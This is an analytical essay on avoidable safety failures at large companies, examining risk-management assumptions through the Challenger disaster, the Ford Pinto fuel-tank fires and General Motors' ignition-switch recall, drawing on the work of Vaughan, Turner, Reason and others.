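# How avoidable safety failures at large companies should shape risk management

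## Avoidable failures and two assumptions about companies

An avoidable safety failure is harm from a danger that people inside a company knew of, or could easily have found, when the company could afford to fix it. Such failures happen even at large firms with skilled engineers and safety departments. Carmakers, an aircraft manufacturer and developers of artificial intelligence have all released products with faults that an employee had noticed or a simple check would have exposed. In *The Failure of Hindsight*, Toft (1992) called it one of the most disturbing features of man-made disasters that people often know the cause beforehand and do little or nothing about it. People disagree about how to prevent these failures. Some safety rules rely on the company to behave responsibly, while others are meant to work even when the company gets it wrong.

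An event counts as an avoidable failure only if the company knew of the danger and could have removed it at a bearable cost. The company counts as knowing anything its employees had written down or told each other, and anything it could have learned from a simple check, such as plotting figures already on file or calling back a customer who had complained. A patient's death from a well-known complication that no surgeon can yet prevent is not avoidable, because it fails the second condition.

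Unforeseeable accidents fail the knowledge test, but not every accident is unforeseeable. The engineering paper *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* uses a definition of an accident as unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". The sociologist Charles Perrow found that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented (quoted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*), even though his normal accident theory holds that some accidents in complex, tightly linked systems are inevitable.

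Deliberate fraud is a separate problem, even though it may pass both tests. The people responsible know what they are hiding and hide it for gain, so it calls for detection and punishment. From outside, fraud and avoidable failure can look alike, since in either case the files show afterwards that somebody knew. Hindsight makes them harder to tell apart. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2024) notes in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* that people typically define failures in retrospect, and that what counts as one depends partly on who is judging. A fair knowledge test should therefore be based on the information the company had at the time and how it could reasonably have interpreted it then.

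Risk management is the set of roles, rules and checks by which an organisation finds dangers, judges them, acts on them and decides whether to proceed. At a firm that makes kettles, for example, a tester notices that a handle works loose after a few hundred boils. Someone estimates how often this will happen at home and how badly it could scald people. The designers add a second rivet as a safeguard, which is any technical or organisational barrier meant to stop a danger from causing harm. Then a manager with the authority to hold back the shipment decides whether the kettle goes on sale. Each step can fail: the tester may stop after fifty boils, the estimate may be far too low, the designers may be busy with next year's model, or the manager may never hear about the handle.

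Anyone who designs such arrangements has to make assumptions about the company that will run them. The responsibility assumption is that a well-meaning, competent company will notice dangers and act on them. The error assumption is that the company will at some point misjudge a danger or fail to act, so safeguards must work when it does. Everyday rules can be based on either assumption. A rule against driving when too tired relies on drivers to act responsibly, because nobody tests them for tiredness before they set off. A rule that household circuits must have a fuse or circuit breaker is based on the expectation that people will make mistakes. The breaker trips when someone plugs in too many heaters, however careful that person usually is.

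One can hold the error assumption without accusing companies of anything. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in medicine and industry, wrote in *Human error* (2000) that errors are "to be expected, even in the best organisations". Someone who holds the responsibility assumption can also accept that staff make mistakes, provided the company can be trusted to catch them.

### Why companies break safety rules

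Regulators also work from a picture of the company they are dealing with. In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three such pictures, drawn from interviews with American inspectors and with managers at foundries, refineries, nursing homes, dairies and other regulated businesses.

One assumption is that a company is an amoral calculator, which breaks a rule whenever the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the gain is $1 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, a fine of less than $10 million will not stop it. On this view, the regulator's role is to act as a policeman, inspecting often and punishing hard enough to make violations unprofitable.

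The political citizen ordinarily obeys the law but resists rules that its managers think unreasonable. With this kind of company, the regulator has to act more like a politician, hearing objections, explaining the rule and bargaining over how it applies on a particular site. The incompetent organisation means to comply but fails because its managers do not know the rule or have lost track of what their staff are doing. It needs the regulator to act as a consultant and teach it.

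Kagan and Scholz thought that any of these roles does harm when the regulator has misread the company. A manager who never understood the rule learns little from a heavy fine, and a fine may make a merely stubborn firm hostile. A calculator can take advantage of friendly advice. They had reason to expect companies to differ, because three refineries in the same part of California, which inspectors visited almost every day, had sharply different violation rates. Kagan and Scholz did not present their interviews as a representative sample, so the scheme is better evidence that all three types of company exist than of how common each one is.

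The pictures fit the two assumptions only loosely. The political citizen is closest to the company that the responsibility assumption describes, though its judgement of what is reasonable may be wrong. The incompetent organisation fits the error assumption most clearly. The calculator fits neither well, since it sees the danger and chooses not to pay for the remedy. A safeguard that works even when the company fails to act will still help against a calculator, unless the calculator is free to remove it.

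*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) described the amoral calculator, a company that weighs the costs and benefits of misconduct, as the most widely accepted model of corporate crime, but argued that researchers had seldom tested it. One of the studies it reviewed, by Peter Grabosky, examined 17 cases of misconduct and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Grabosky's cases involved public bodies, however, and a profit-seeking firm may well calculate more. Still, according to Scholz (1997), factories become safer after the US workplace safety agency fines them, but the size of the fine makes little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers multiply penalties by probabilities. Perhaps the fine works mainly by getting the attention of someone senior.

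More recent research has not settled the matter. In *The Criminology of Regulation*, Simpson and van Rooij (2026) report on a review of 33 studies that followed companies over time. Most of the studies found that offending was common and that a small number of firms accounted for a disproportionate share of detected violations. Either a few firms that persistently break rules out of calculation or a few badly run firms would produce this pattern.

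### How warnings come to nothing

If many failures do not begin with a calculation, something else must explain why companies fail to act on warnings in their files. The British sociologist Barry Turner looked for an explanation in the reports of public inquiries into disasters. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) described what he found as failures of foresight.

Turner's sequence, as set out in *Barry Turner*, starts from an apparently normal state in which an organisation has settled beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions based on them. During an incubation period that often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices or understands them. An incident then reveals that the beliefs were wrong, the disaster begins, rescuers improvise, and eventually people revise what they believe. Turner gave several reasons why people miss the warning signs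 during incubation. Staff may be fixed on a smaller problem that hides the larger one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated work, precautions fall out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst.

He also argued that size matters because one person's slip rarely causes a disaster without a large organisation's resources and a good deal of time. A big company carries out a mistaken plan with the same staff, budgets and discipline it would use for a sound one.

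Perrow pointed out a weakness in this evidence. Inquiries examine systems that failed but not similar ones that did not. Ignored warnings may be just as common in companies that never have a disaster, so Turner's work explains how a failure develops much better than it predicts which company will have one.

Reason explained accidents by picturing a hazardous system's safeguards as a row of layers, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained operators and written procedures, each with holes in it like a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes open, close and move, and harm follows when holes in many layers briefly line up and let the hazard through. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as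 short staffing, unworkable procedures and alarms that nobody trusts. Designers and senior managers create these, sometimes years before an accident, so a company can find and repair them in advance. Reason proposed both making dangerous errors rarer and, because some will always occur, building systems that contain the damage.

The Swiss cheese model is popular and has been much simplified in use. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces its development over ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall, and discusses its critics. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* raises the doubt that the image draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. The protection that safeguards give also depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a product has three safeguards and each fails once in a hundred times. If they fail independently, all three fail together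 once in a million times. But if a single fault, such as a budget cut that weakens all three, defeats them together once in a thousand times, the protection is roughly a thousand times worse than that calculation suggests. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a company will miss it if it counts its safeguards without checking what they share.

### The Challenger launch decision

Vaughan's work explains how capable people can tolerate a weakness in their defences that they have already seen. Her main case is NASA, the US government's space agency, and its contractor Morton Thiokol, but she argues that the pattern applies to organisations in general. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch and its seven astronauts died. A joint had failed in one of the solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in Utah. Two rubber O-rings sealed the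 joint, the second as a back-up for the first.

Normalisation of deviance is Vaughan's term for how a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed yet. For the boosters it began in 1981, when engineers found damage to the O-rings after expecting none in flight. They looked for the cause, believed they had fixed it, and saw no damage on the next launch. When damage came back, they again treated it as a raised risk, analysed it, and reclassified it as acceptable. Their tests indicated that the second ring would hold if the first one failed. They used each decision as the baseline for the next, so the amount of damage they considered normal kept growing. The second ring was also a flawed back-up in the cold, which could stiffen both rings at once.

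Many people outside the booster group were responsible for catching this kind of problem, but they did not. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. NASA held a formal four-level review before every launch, with critics assigned to attack the analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and Vaughan describes how reviewers depended on each working group for the facts about its own component and could challenge only what that group presented.

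The forecast for the Challenger launch was colder than for any earlier flight, and the evening before, Thiokol's engineers wanted to postpone it. Vaughan reconstructs the two-hour teleconference that followed, which involved 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Production pressure, the influence of deadlines, costs and competitors on safety decisions, affected it from the start. The engineers hurried to finish before the ground crew began fuelling after midnight, so they divided up the charts and faxed them before anyone had discussed them as a set. The final chart advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 °C), but figures on some of the others contradicted that limit, and NASA's managers in Alabama attacked the analysis.

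Thiokol then left the call for a private discussion. Four of its managers, without the engineers, reversed the recommendation and supported the launch. When NASA asked whether anyone had more to say, no one spoke. The people in Alabama and Florida did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that many people there agreed with them and had been preparing to cancel.

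Challenger passes both tests. The danger was knowable. After the accident, two investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with O-ring damage across all the earlier launches and found a conclusive link between cold and damage. The data had been available before the accident, but no one had charted it. The remedy was to wait for warmer weather. A 53-degree limit would have significantly disrupted the schedule by delaying many later flights too, but that was a small loss compared with a shuttle and its crew.

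It is less clear who was to blame. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch flawed and found that those who made it did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' continuing opposition. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in Alabama, reports that the Commission thought managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to tell senior officials. Vaughan expected the records to show that managers had broken rules, but found that they had followed NASA's procedures. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

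Her account is persuasive about how the decision looked from inside, but less so as a defence of it. A series of steps can each seem reasonable to the people taking them and still be a bad way to treat damage that nobody had predicted. If she is right that staff followed the rules, harsher penalties for breaking them would not have stopped the launch, because following procedure had reassured everyone that the risk was acceptable. NASA made many safety changes afterwards, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to another kind of recurring damage that its staff had learned to treat as routine. The official investigators concluded that the agency had never fixed the causes of the first disaster.

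## The Ford Pinto fires and the dispute over whether Ford calculated

The Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford sold from 1970 to 1980, led many people to see companies as amoral calculators. *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) noted that it had been the standard example of amoral corporate behaviour for two decades. A Pinto's fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind, and people burned to death. In Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the journalist Mark Dowie accused Ford of knowing about the danger before it sold a single car, and of leaving the tank unchanged because a cost-benefit analysis showed that the cost of a safer one would exceed the benefit. Later researchers disputed both the number of deaths and the claim that anyone at Ford had made such a choice.

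### A car designed in 25 months

To compete with Volkswagen and the Japanese makers, Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. A new model normally took about 43 months from conception to production, but according to Mother Jones, Ford allowed just under 25 for the Pinto. Making the machines that press and cut the parts takes about 18 months, so Ford started on them while engineers were still designing the car. After that, a change to the structure could mean changing the machines too.

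Much of the public information about the Pinto's design comes from *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a California Court of Appeal ruling in a lawsuit over one of the fires. The judges found that Ford styled the car before engineering it, and that the styling forced the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb an impact. The axle housing had exposed bolt heads that could pierce a tank pushed against them. European and Japanese makers preferred to put the tank above the axle in cars this small.

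But other American small cars also had tanks behind the axle. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, re-examined the case in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on the ethics of the case, Schwartz cited documents suggesting that Ford had meant to put the tank above the axle until it ran into difficulties with the hatchback. Harold MacDonald, the vice president in charge of car engineering, had lost his father in a fuel-tank fire after a crash in a Ford Model A. Lee and Ermann report that he thought a tank above the axle was less safe because it brought the fuel closer to the passengers.

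Ford's crash tests showed that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. When a moving barrier hit prototypes from behind at 21 miles per hour, the tank slid forward and was punctured. A production Pinto that hit a fixed barrier at the same speed lost its filler neck, and a bolt head punctured its tank. Mother Jones reported that only three tanks survived eleven tests before the launch, which averaged 31 miles per hour. One of those tanks was shielded from the bolts by a one-pound plastic baffle that cost a dollar, another had a piece of steel between it and the bumper, and the third had a rubber lining. Ford used none of these in the cars it sold.

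According to the appeal judges, a shield between the axle and the tank would have cost $2.35 a car. For $15.30, they said, Ford could have added reinforcing beams, a smooth axle housing, a stronger bumper and eight more inches of crush space, which would have kept the tank safe when a large car hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The judges also concluded that the test results had reached the executives who approved production. But because Ford was appealing against a verdict, they had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favour of the people suing it, so their account is closer to the plaintiffs' best case than to a neutral history.

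Lee and Ermann found that engineers had read the tests differently at the time. Ford was still working out how to crash-test fuel systems, and the stated aim of one test in November 1970 was to develop a procedure. Hitting a fixed barrier at 21.5 miles per hour is roughly as severe as being hit by another car at 35, and some engineers thought few drivers would experience such forces. Others were worried but kept it to themselves.

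When Ford began producing the Pinto in August 1970, no federal rule covered rear impacts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, had proposed a 20-mile-per-hour test with a moving barrier in January 1969. In August 1970, it proposed a harsher test with a fixed barrier instead. Ford objected to the harsher test and was the only manufacturer to adopt the milder one as its own target for 1973 models. NHTSA's final standard applied only from the 1977 model year.

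### Two votes against a recall

Dennis Gioia, who later became a management scholar, was Ford's recall coordinator when reports of the fires began to arrive in 1973. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), he explained why they did not strike him as unusual. He had inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, half of them about safety, and relied on standard rules to manage the workload. A fault justified a recall if it happened often or if staff could trace it directly to a design defect. The reports of Pintos "lighting up" in low-speed crashes met neither condition, because there were very few of them and nobody at first assumed that a part had failed.

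After looking at a burned-out Pinto, Gioia called a meeting, and the group voted unanimously not to recall the car. According to Lee and Ermann, its members knew nothing of the crash tests or of any cost-benefit analysis. Gioia later learned about the tests and called a second meeting, but his colleagues still saw no defect. The Pinto met Ford's own standard, no federal standard contradicted it, and they believed any small, light car would crumple when hit from behind.

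Gioia was writing almost twenty years later about his own part in the affair, so he may remember it in his own favor. Still, his account fits what Vaughan called structural secrecy, since the test results and the accident reports were in different parts of the company. And once the car had met the target Ford set for itself, the recall group treated that as proof that the car was safe. NHTSA was no quicker to act. In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the agency to order a recall after reports of three deaths and four serious injuries, but the agency found too little evidence to open a defect investigation.

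### Verdict, recall and acquittal

In an August 1977 article, Dowie put the number of burn deaths at 500 and possibly as high as 900. NHTSA opened an investigation the same month and found 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire between 1970 and mid-1977. It did not establish how many of the 27 would have survived the impact without the fire. NHTSA may have missed some deaths, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and Dowie's figure was almost certainly far too high.

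In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. In February 1978, the jury in the *Grimshaw* lawsuit awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal let that stand.

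NHTSA tested the Pinto under unusually harsh conditions. Its engineers used a large, heavy car instead of the standard barrier, weighted the car's nose so that it would slide under the Pinto's bumper, filled the Pinto's tank with petrol and left the headlights on as a possible source of ignition. Lee and Ermann report that an agency engineer, later asked why NHTSA had forced a recall when most small cars of the time would have failed too, replied that "just because your friends get away with shoplifting" doesn't mean you should.

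In June 1978 Ford agreed to recall 1.4 million Pintos and Mercury Bobcats, a sister model, while disputing that the cars were defective. *PE10-031 Docket Submission* (Ditlow, 2011) reproduces the recall papers, in which Ford described the repair as a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a polyethylene shield in front of the tank. The work took less than an hour. The shield did much the same job as the one-dollar baffle in the early crash test.

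That August a van hit a 1973 Pinto in Indiana and three teenage girls died. Prosecutors charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide. *The pinto legacy* (Becker, Jipson and colleagues, 2000) describes the case as a landmark. According to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, publicity against Ford was so strong that the trial was moved some fifty miles to the town of Winamac. Ford's lawyers showed films in which similar vans did similar damage to other cars, and in 1980 the jury acquitted the company. Neither trial settles how dangerous the car was. The Indiana charge depended on how Ford had handled the recall, and a criminal jury needs stronger proof than a civil one.

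### What the Grush-Saunby memo counted

The most famous document in the affair is a seven-page memo from 1973 in which two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, compared the yearly costs and benefits of a proposed rule on fuel leaks. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprinted their figures, which work out as follows.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
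| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.53 million |
| Cars modified | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks modified | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| Total cost | | | $137.5 million |

The cost was nearly three times the benefit. On these figures, the change would have been worth making only if it cost less than $4 a vehicle or if a life was valued at at least about $690,000. The $200,000 value for a life came from NHTSA, which estimated in 1972 that a road death cost society $200,725. A teaching case from AGSM, an Australian business school, lists some of the components of that estimate, including $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral. Ford's calculation did not include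 what the company expected to pay in court.

The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas the Pinto fires that made the news followed rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were one year's US sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers. Ford sold about 544,000 Pintos in the car's best year, so most of the 180 deaths would have happened in other vehicles. Grush and Saunby wrote their analysis for the regulator, as part of Ford's case against the rule, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot have been the reason for launching the car.

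Dowie explained that Ford used the memo for lobbying, but he also called it an internal analysis and said it was why Ford waited eight years to improve the tank. The second account is the one that spread. The AGSM case gives the same figures and then states that Ford used them to decide against modifying the Pinto. Correcting that mistake still leaves Ford arguing that $11 a vehicle was too much to pay to prevent 180 deaths a year, although it made the argument openly, to an agency that accepted the method.

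### What evidence of calculation remains

Without the memo, the case that Ford calculated depends mostly on two pieces of evidence from the *Grimshaw* trial. One is the testimony of Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme. He said senior managers knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money. Copp was well placed to know, but he was in dispute with the company. He said Ford had forced him to retire early for speaking out on safety, while Ford said the reasons were his absences and poor work.

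The other document is a report that Ford engineers presented at a product review meeting in April 1971, known at the trial as exhibit 125. They recommended waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit all Ford cars with a padded cover for the fuel tank or a bladder inside it. The parts cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The California Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to infer that managers knew they could make the tank safe at that price and delayed the fix to increase profits.

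This was a calculation, but a narrower one than Dowie described. Ford's engineers were working out how late the company could add the parts and still meet the federal standard they expected, and the same report put the cost of meeting that standard at $100 million over 1973 to 1976. The judges mention no estimate of how many people would burn during the delay or of what the lawsuits would cost, so Ford seems to have estimated the cost of the parts but not the harm from delaying them.

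Lee and Ermann argue that "there never was a 'decision' to market an unsafe vehicle" and that the Pinto was the routine product of separate departments. This is persuasive for the recall group, whose members lacked the information needed to trade lives for money. It is less convincing for the people who planned the cars. Schwartz himself reported that in October 1971 Ford officials considered several changes to the tank and decided to wait until NHTSA had made its position clear. They may not have thought of the car as unsafe, but they did choose to put off changing the tank.

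Accident figures support part of the defence. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, a trial exhibit cited by Schwartz put fatal accidents with fire at 7.0 a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars in general. This makes it hard to call the car a firetrap. But rear-end collisions accounted for only about 15% of fatal fire crashes, so a weak tank could easily have little visible effect on the total. For deaths in rear-end fires alone, a separate Ford analysis gave the Pinto a rate of 2.74, about a fifth higher than the 2.24 for other small cars. Even that comparison is rough, because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine at the back and its tank elsewhere, and the Pintos included later models with the improved tank.

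The Pinto was therefore probably an ordinary small car, except that it was more vulnerable than most in one kind of crash. It still counts as an avoidable failure, because Ford's own tests had revealed the weakness and a cheap shield would have reduced it. It is uncertain how many lives the shield would have saved. When the federal standard finally took effect, it reduced fires in car crashes but had no measurable effect on deaths.

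### Safeguards for the two kinds of company

If a company makes safety decisions by comparing costs, courts and regulators can influence it by changing those costs. The jury's award of $125 million was six times the saving in exhibit 125, and even the reduced award, for a single crash, was a sixth of that saving. A compulsory crash test is more direct, because a car that fails can't be sold, however much money its maker would save. A test would also have worked if Ford's managers had simply failed to see the danger. But a company that compares costs in this way has reason to fight such a rule, and Mother Jones reported that Ford lobbied against the rear-impact standard for eight years.

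Penalties would have done less to change the decisions of Gioia's recall group, whose members did not think they were doing anything wrong. Decades later, General Motors staff also failed to recognise a defect, in the ignition switch, as a safety problem. Gioia's group needed to see the crash-test results at its first meeting and to have a lower threshold for investigating rare but deadly faults. Someone from outside the group could also have asked whether meeting Ford's own standard made the car safe. These measures cost little, so a well-meaning company would have little reason to resist them, but a company that weighed safety against profit could adopt them all, learn exactly how weak the tank was and still decide not to fix it.

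Punishing companies for weighing safety against cost can also make it harder for them to see their risks. Schwartz thought that many manufacturers avoid doing so because juries find it unconscionable. Yet two weeks before the *Grimshaw* case went to the jury, California's Supreme Court issued a ruling that, in his reading, encouraged manufacturers to consider such trade-offs. If engineers learn not to write down how many deaths they expect, their managers will know less about the danger when they decide whether to sell the car.

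## General Motors' ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars whose ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM engineers had known for more than a decade that the key turned too easily. As at Ford, most of the people who handled the problem did not think it was dangerous. Some of them did by 2012, but GM took almost two more years to begin the recall.

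Two investigations reconstructed what happened. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, whose team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) traces the delay through GM's committees. The other account is a statement of facts that GM admitted to prosecutors, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

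### A switch that failed its own test

A spring-loaded plunger inside the switch held the key in place. In March 2001 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the part, specified that turning the key out of "run" should take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque. A 150-gram weight hanging from the end of a 10-centimetre lever exerts about that much. The supplier's early versions repeatedly fell short of this minimum. In early 2002 the supplier warned DeGiorgio that a stronger plunger might strain other components, cost more and delay production. He replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on.

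GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, and then into the Chevrolet Cobalt on DeGiorgio's recommendation. According to *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), given to the US Senate, a single engineer had approved the part, and the people who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013. An internal report on the Ion had recorded the weak plunger in July 2001, so other people at GM could have objected. Valukas later recommended that GM set up a procedure for reviewing approvals of parts that miss their specification.

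### Stalling as a matter of convenience

Customers complained almost at once. In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on a GM test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). That November, GM engineers opened an inquiry into changing the design of new cars, the first of six over five years. They considered a stronger switch and a different key. The existing key had a slot for the key ring, which let the ring slide to one side and pull with more leverage. Replacing the slot with a hole would have made stalls much rarer and cost less than a dollar a car.

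The proposals went to two committees. One brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that someone would notice if a fault in one system affected another. A presentation to that committee in March 2005 listed two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry the same month because no fix made "an acceptable business case". It opened a second inquiry in May and at first chose the new key, but the engineers then dropped it.

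Valukas's explanation is that the engineers did not know that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. Because they had classed the stalls as an inconvenience, they treated the fix as an ordinary question of cost. By 2001, some GM employees understood that the airbags would not work without power, but the people studying the stalls did not have this in mind. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

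This is only part of the explanation, because the engineers knew that a stalled car lost its power steering and power brakes. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought this could be dangerous and wanted it fixed regardless of cost, but his colleagues overruled him. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, including some by other manufacturers, and GM had lost a court case over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect.

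In June 2005, two of GM's safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM then told a newspaper that it did not believe this was a safety issue. That summer, the group that investigated faults in cars already on the road took the problem to the first stage of GM's recall process, where managers decided against a recall.

Instead, GM sent dealers a service bulletin offering a plastic insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. An earlier notice had described the problem as a stall, but a senior manager kept that word out of the bulletin to avoid attracting the attention of NHTSA, the safety regulator. He may well have believed that the stalls were harmless, but he evidently thought the regulator might disagree. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found the bulletin. Only about 430 customers ever received the insert.

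By then people had begun to die in crashes where the airbags did not inflate. A 37-year-old mother died in an Ion in July 2004. A passenger in another Ion died that November, and the driver pleaded guilty to negligent homicide. The Ion's crash recorder could not store data after the car lost power, so investigators got no clue from it. The Cobalt's recorder could, and after a 16-year-old driver died in a Cobalt in Maryland in July 2005, its data showed that the key had been in the "accessory" position.

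### A new switch with the old part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger, which fixed the problem in new cars, but GM did nothing about the cars it had already sold. DeGiorgio kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice. The two versions looked the same unless someone took them apart, so investigators could not understand why later cars had far fewer of these crashes.

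DeGiorgio knew the switch had changed, and so did an engineer working on a different fault in the Ion, who noted in March 2007 that the plunger had become stronger. But when a safety engineer asked DeGiorgio in 2009 whether the switch had changed, he said that nothing had changed that would affect the problem, according to Fortune (2014). He gave a similar answer in 2012. Valukas thought that GM would have recalled the cars sooner if others had known about the change. DeGiorgio did not explain why he left the part number unchanged.

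People outside GM connected the ignition switch to the airbag failures years before the company did. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, a police officer wrote that the key seemed to have been in the "accessory" position, which prevented the airbags from inflating. In April 2007, researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion about the crash and cited GM's own service bulletin.

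NHTSA questioned GM about the airbags that spring. GM assigned an engineer to track the crashes and put the matter before the first stage of its recall process in May, but the investigations group did not follow up. Congressional staff concluded NHTSA had enough information to identify a possible defect in 2007 but never explored the link the police officer had made, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014).

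By mid-2007, the service bulletin described the stalls, GM's airbag engineer was tracking the crashes, DeGiorgio had fixed the switch, and an outside report explained how the problems were connected. No one at GM was responsible for combining this information.

GM had two more opportunities to address the fault before lawsuits forced it to act. In 2009 it finally adopted the key with a hole, but only for new Cobalts. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and accepted that a loss of power steering was itself a safety defect. The ignition switch also caused a loss of power steering, but GM did not recall the cars for that. Nine days after the steering recall, a 29-year-old woman died in Georgia when her 2005 Cobalt crashed with its key in the "accessory" position.

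### Meetings without an owner

Only a committee of three vice presidents could order a recall. They held the decision right, which is the recognised authority of a named person or group to stop, delay or approve something. But they normally considered a fault only after the investigations group had taken it to a weekly meeting and other committees had reviewed it, so a fault the investigators did not raise would not normally reach them.

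GM's lawyers saw the pattern by early 2011 because they were handling the claims from the crashes. Outside lawyers warned that a jury might award punitive damages. In July 2011 the legal department took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the investigations group, which assigned someone to the case. He had made little progress by March 2012.

Several GM engineers went to a scrapyard to look for an electrical fault and noticed that a Cobalt's key turned very easily. They bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop and measured the force needed to turn it. One of them then found the old customer complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and told his boss that the switch was probably why the airbags had failed. In May 2012 they returned with better instruments and confirmed that the switches in most of the 2003 to 2007 model-year cars they tested fell short of the 2001 specification.

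The law required GM to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Instead, its staff spent months in occasional meetings outside the recall process. They wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a full explanation of why later cars were unaffected. At a lawyers' meeting in July 2012, a new recruit asked why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. The others said the engineers were still working on a solution, and the recruit concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

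Valukas reported two expressions that GM employees used for this sort of behaviour. According to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the "GM salute" meant crossing one's arms and pointing each hand at somebody else, to assign them the responsibility. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, had described to him the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting nods in agreement with a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) recounts that Valukas also wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and that he could not tell who had made the decisions.

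These expressions come from witnesses' accounts, which show that employees recognised the habit but do not establish how common it was. They also fit the later years better than the earlier ones. Until 2012, the main problem was that nobody had put the facts together, which better information sharing could have solved. After the second visit to the scrapyard, the investigators, their managers and the lawyers all had the essential facts, but nobody was responsible for starting the recall by a fixed date, even with an incomplete explanation.

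### The lawsuit and the recall

The family of the woman who died in Georgia sued GM, and an engineer working for their lawyer took apart two switches and compared them. On 29 April 2013 the lawyer showed DeGiorgio X-ray photographs in which the plunger from the later car was clearly longer. DeGiorgio, testifying under oath, said he knew of no change that would explain it. The next day he took apart two switches himself and saw the difference. He has said that he told his boss and another supervisor, and that they advised him to leave it to the lawyers.

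The family's engineer provided an independent check, meaning a review by someone whose pay, career and information do not depend on the people under review. The check was cheap, and GM's investigators could have made it at any time since 2007. GM still hired its own expert, and its internal investigator paused his work. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when the airbag in his Cobalt failed to inflate. The expert confirmed the change to the switch in July, and GM settled the Georgia case for $5 million in August.

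The switch finally entered the recall process on 5 November 2013. Two days later, GM staff told NHTSA that the company took an average of 13 days from that point to reach a decision, but this decision took 87 days. Managers postponed the vice presidents' vote twice, and when the committee met in December it asked for more study. One manager warned against announcing a defect before GM could repair the cars. The vice presidents voted for a recall on 31 January 2014.

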